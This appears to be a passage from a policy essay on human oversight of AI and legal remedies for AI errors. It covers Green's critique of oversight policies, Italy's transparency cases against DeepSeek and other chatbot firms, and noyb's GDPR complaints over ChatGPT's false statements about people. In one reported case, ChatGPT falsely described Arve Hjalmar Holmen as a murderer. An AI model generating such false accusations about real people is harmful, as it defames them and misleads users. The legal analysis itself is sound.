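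### Ben Green's criticism of human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 oversight policies. He found that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect of them, and that the policies can make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable because a person is nominally in charge. That person may then take the blame for the algorithm's mistakes, as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

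Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show with evidence that any planned human oversight would work. The public would then be able to review the decision before the agency goes ahead.

His first objection fits the evidence on doctors and software testers, since even physicians with AI training did worse when some of the advice was wrong. So making overseers aware of automation bias may, like a general warning, do little by itself.

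A defender of Article 14 can reply that, besides a human overseer, it requires the company that makes the system to build in the means of oversight. Other parts of the Act require the company to manage risks and make the system sufficiently accurate. Better tools may help people catch errors, as accuracy ratings seemed to do for physicians. Removing the overseer would leave nobody to notice unusual circumstances or reverse an unjust decision about a particular person.

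The reply is a good reason to keep human oversight, but it doesn't show that a particular overseer catches enough errors. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. An organisation could measure an overseer's catch rate by planting known errors among the outputs, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and stop relying on the overseer if the rate was too low. This would answer much of Green's objection and keep the chance to override the system.

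### Italy's case against DeepSeek

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, has addressed the wording and position of AI warnings. In June 2025, it opened an investigation into the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek for allegedly failing to warn users clearly that its answers could be false. According to ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial Intelligence*, the alleged failure could have been an unfair commercial practice under the Italian Consumer Code.

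The authority closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments, as Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments* (2026) reported on 5 January. DeepSeek agreed to display a permanent notice in Italian below the text box. The notice tells users to "always verify the accuracy of the responses", according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. DeepSeek also promised to give people clearer information before they sign up and to invest in technology to reduce hallucinations, but acknowledged that current technology can't prevent them all.

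On 30 April, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) reported similar commitments from the French company Mistral and the Turkish operator of NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots. It closed all three cases without finding that anyone had broken the law.

The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* calls the result a concrete benchmark for adequate transparency. That is too strong, because the commitments bind only these companies and the authority didn't rule on what the law requires of others. The commitments may still serve as a practical model for companies that want to avoid an investigation.

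A notice in Italian is better for Italian users than one they can't read, but the commitments rely heavily on the kind of general warning that had weak and mixed effects in experiments. DeepSeek's promise to reduce hallucinations could help users more, because it doesn't depend on their noticing anything. The case was about what companies tell consumers, so a company that displays the notice could still be liable under the Product Liability Directive for an injury.

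### noyb's complaints about false personal data

noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, argues that a disclaimer can't make up for false statements about a person. It relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data.

noyb filed its first complaint against OpenAI in Austria in April 2024, on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct the date, saying that this was technically impossible. It could block some answers about him, but not the wrong date alone.

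The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a much more damaging error. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it generated a false story that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third. The story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children, which could have made the accusation more believable to someone who knew him slightly.

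OpenAI could argue that accuracy under the GDPR depends on the purpose of the data, and that it doesn't present ChatGPT's output as a reliable record. noyb answers that a company can't opt out of the duty by telling readers that the data may be false. This seems right for an accusation like the one against Holmen, because a notice wouldn't correct the statement.

How OpenAI should correct the error is less clear. A language model has no entry for Holmen that an employee can edit. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the internet and no longer called him a murderer, but noyb objected that the false information might remain inside the model. A reliable filter might be enough if the GDPR requires only that the false statement stop appearing, but OpenAI might have to retrain the model if the law requires removing the information from it.

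It is unclear whether the authorities have decided either complaint. Unlike a claim under the Product Liability Directive, a demand for correction under the GDPR doesn't require proof of injury, so the GDPR is more useful to someone in Holmen's position. But Holmen still had to find the false story himself before he could complain.
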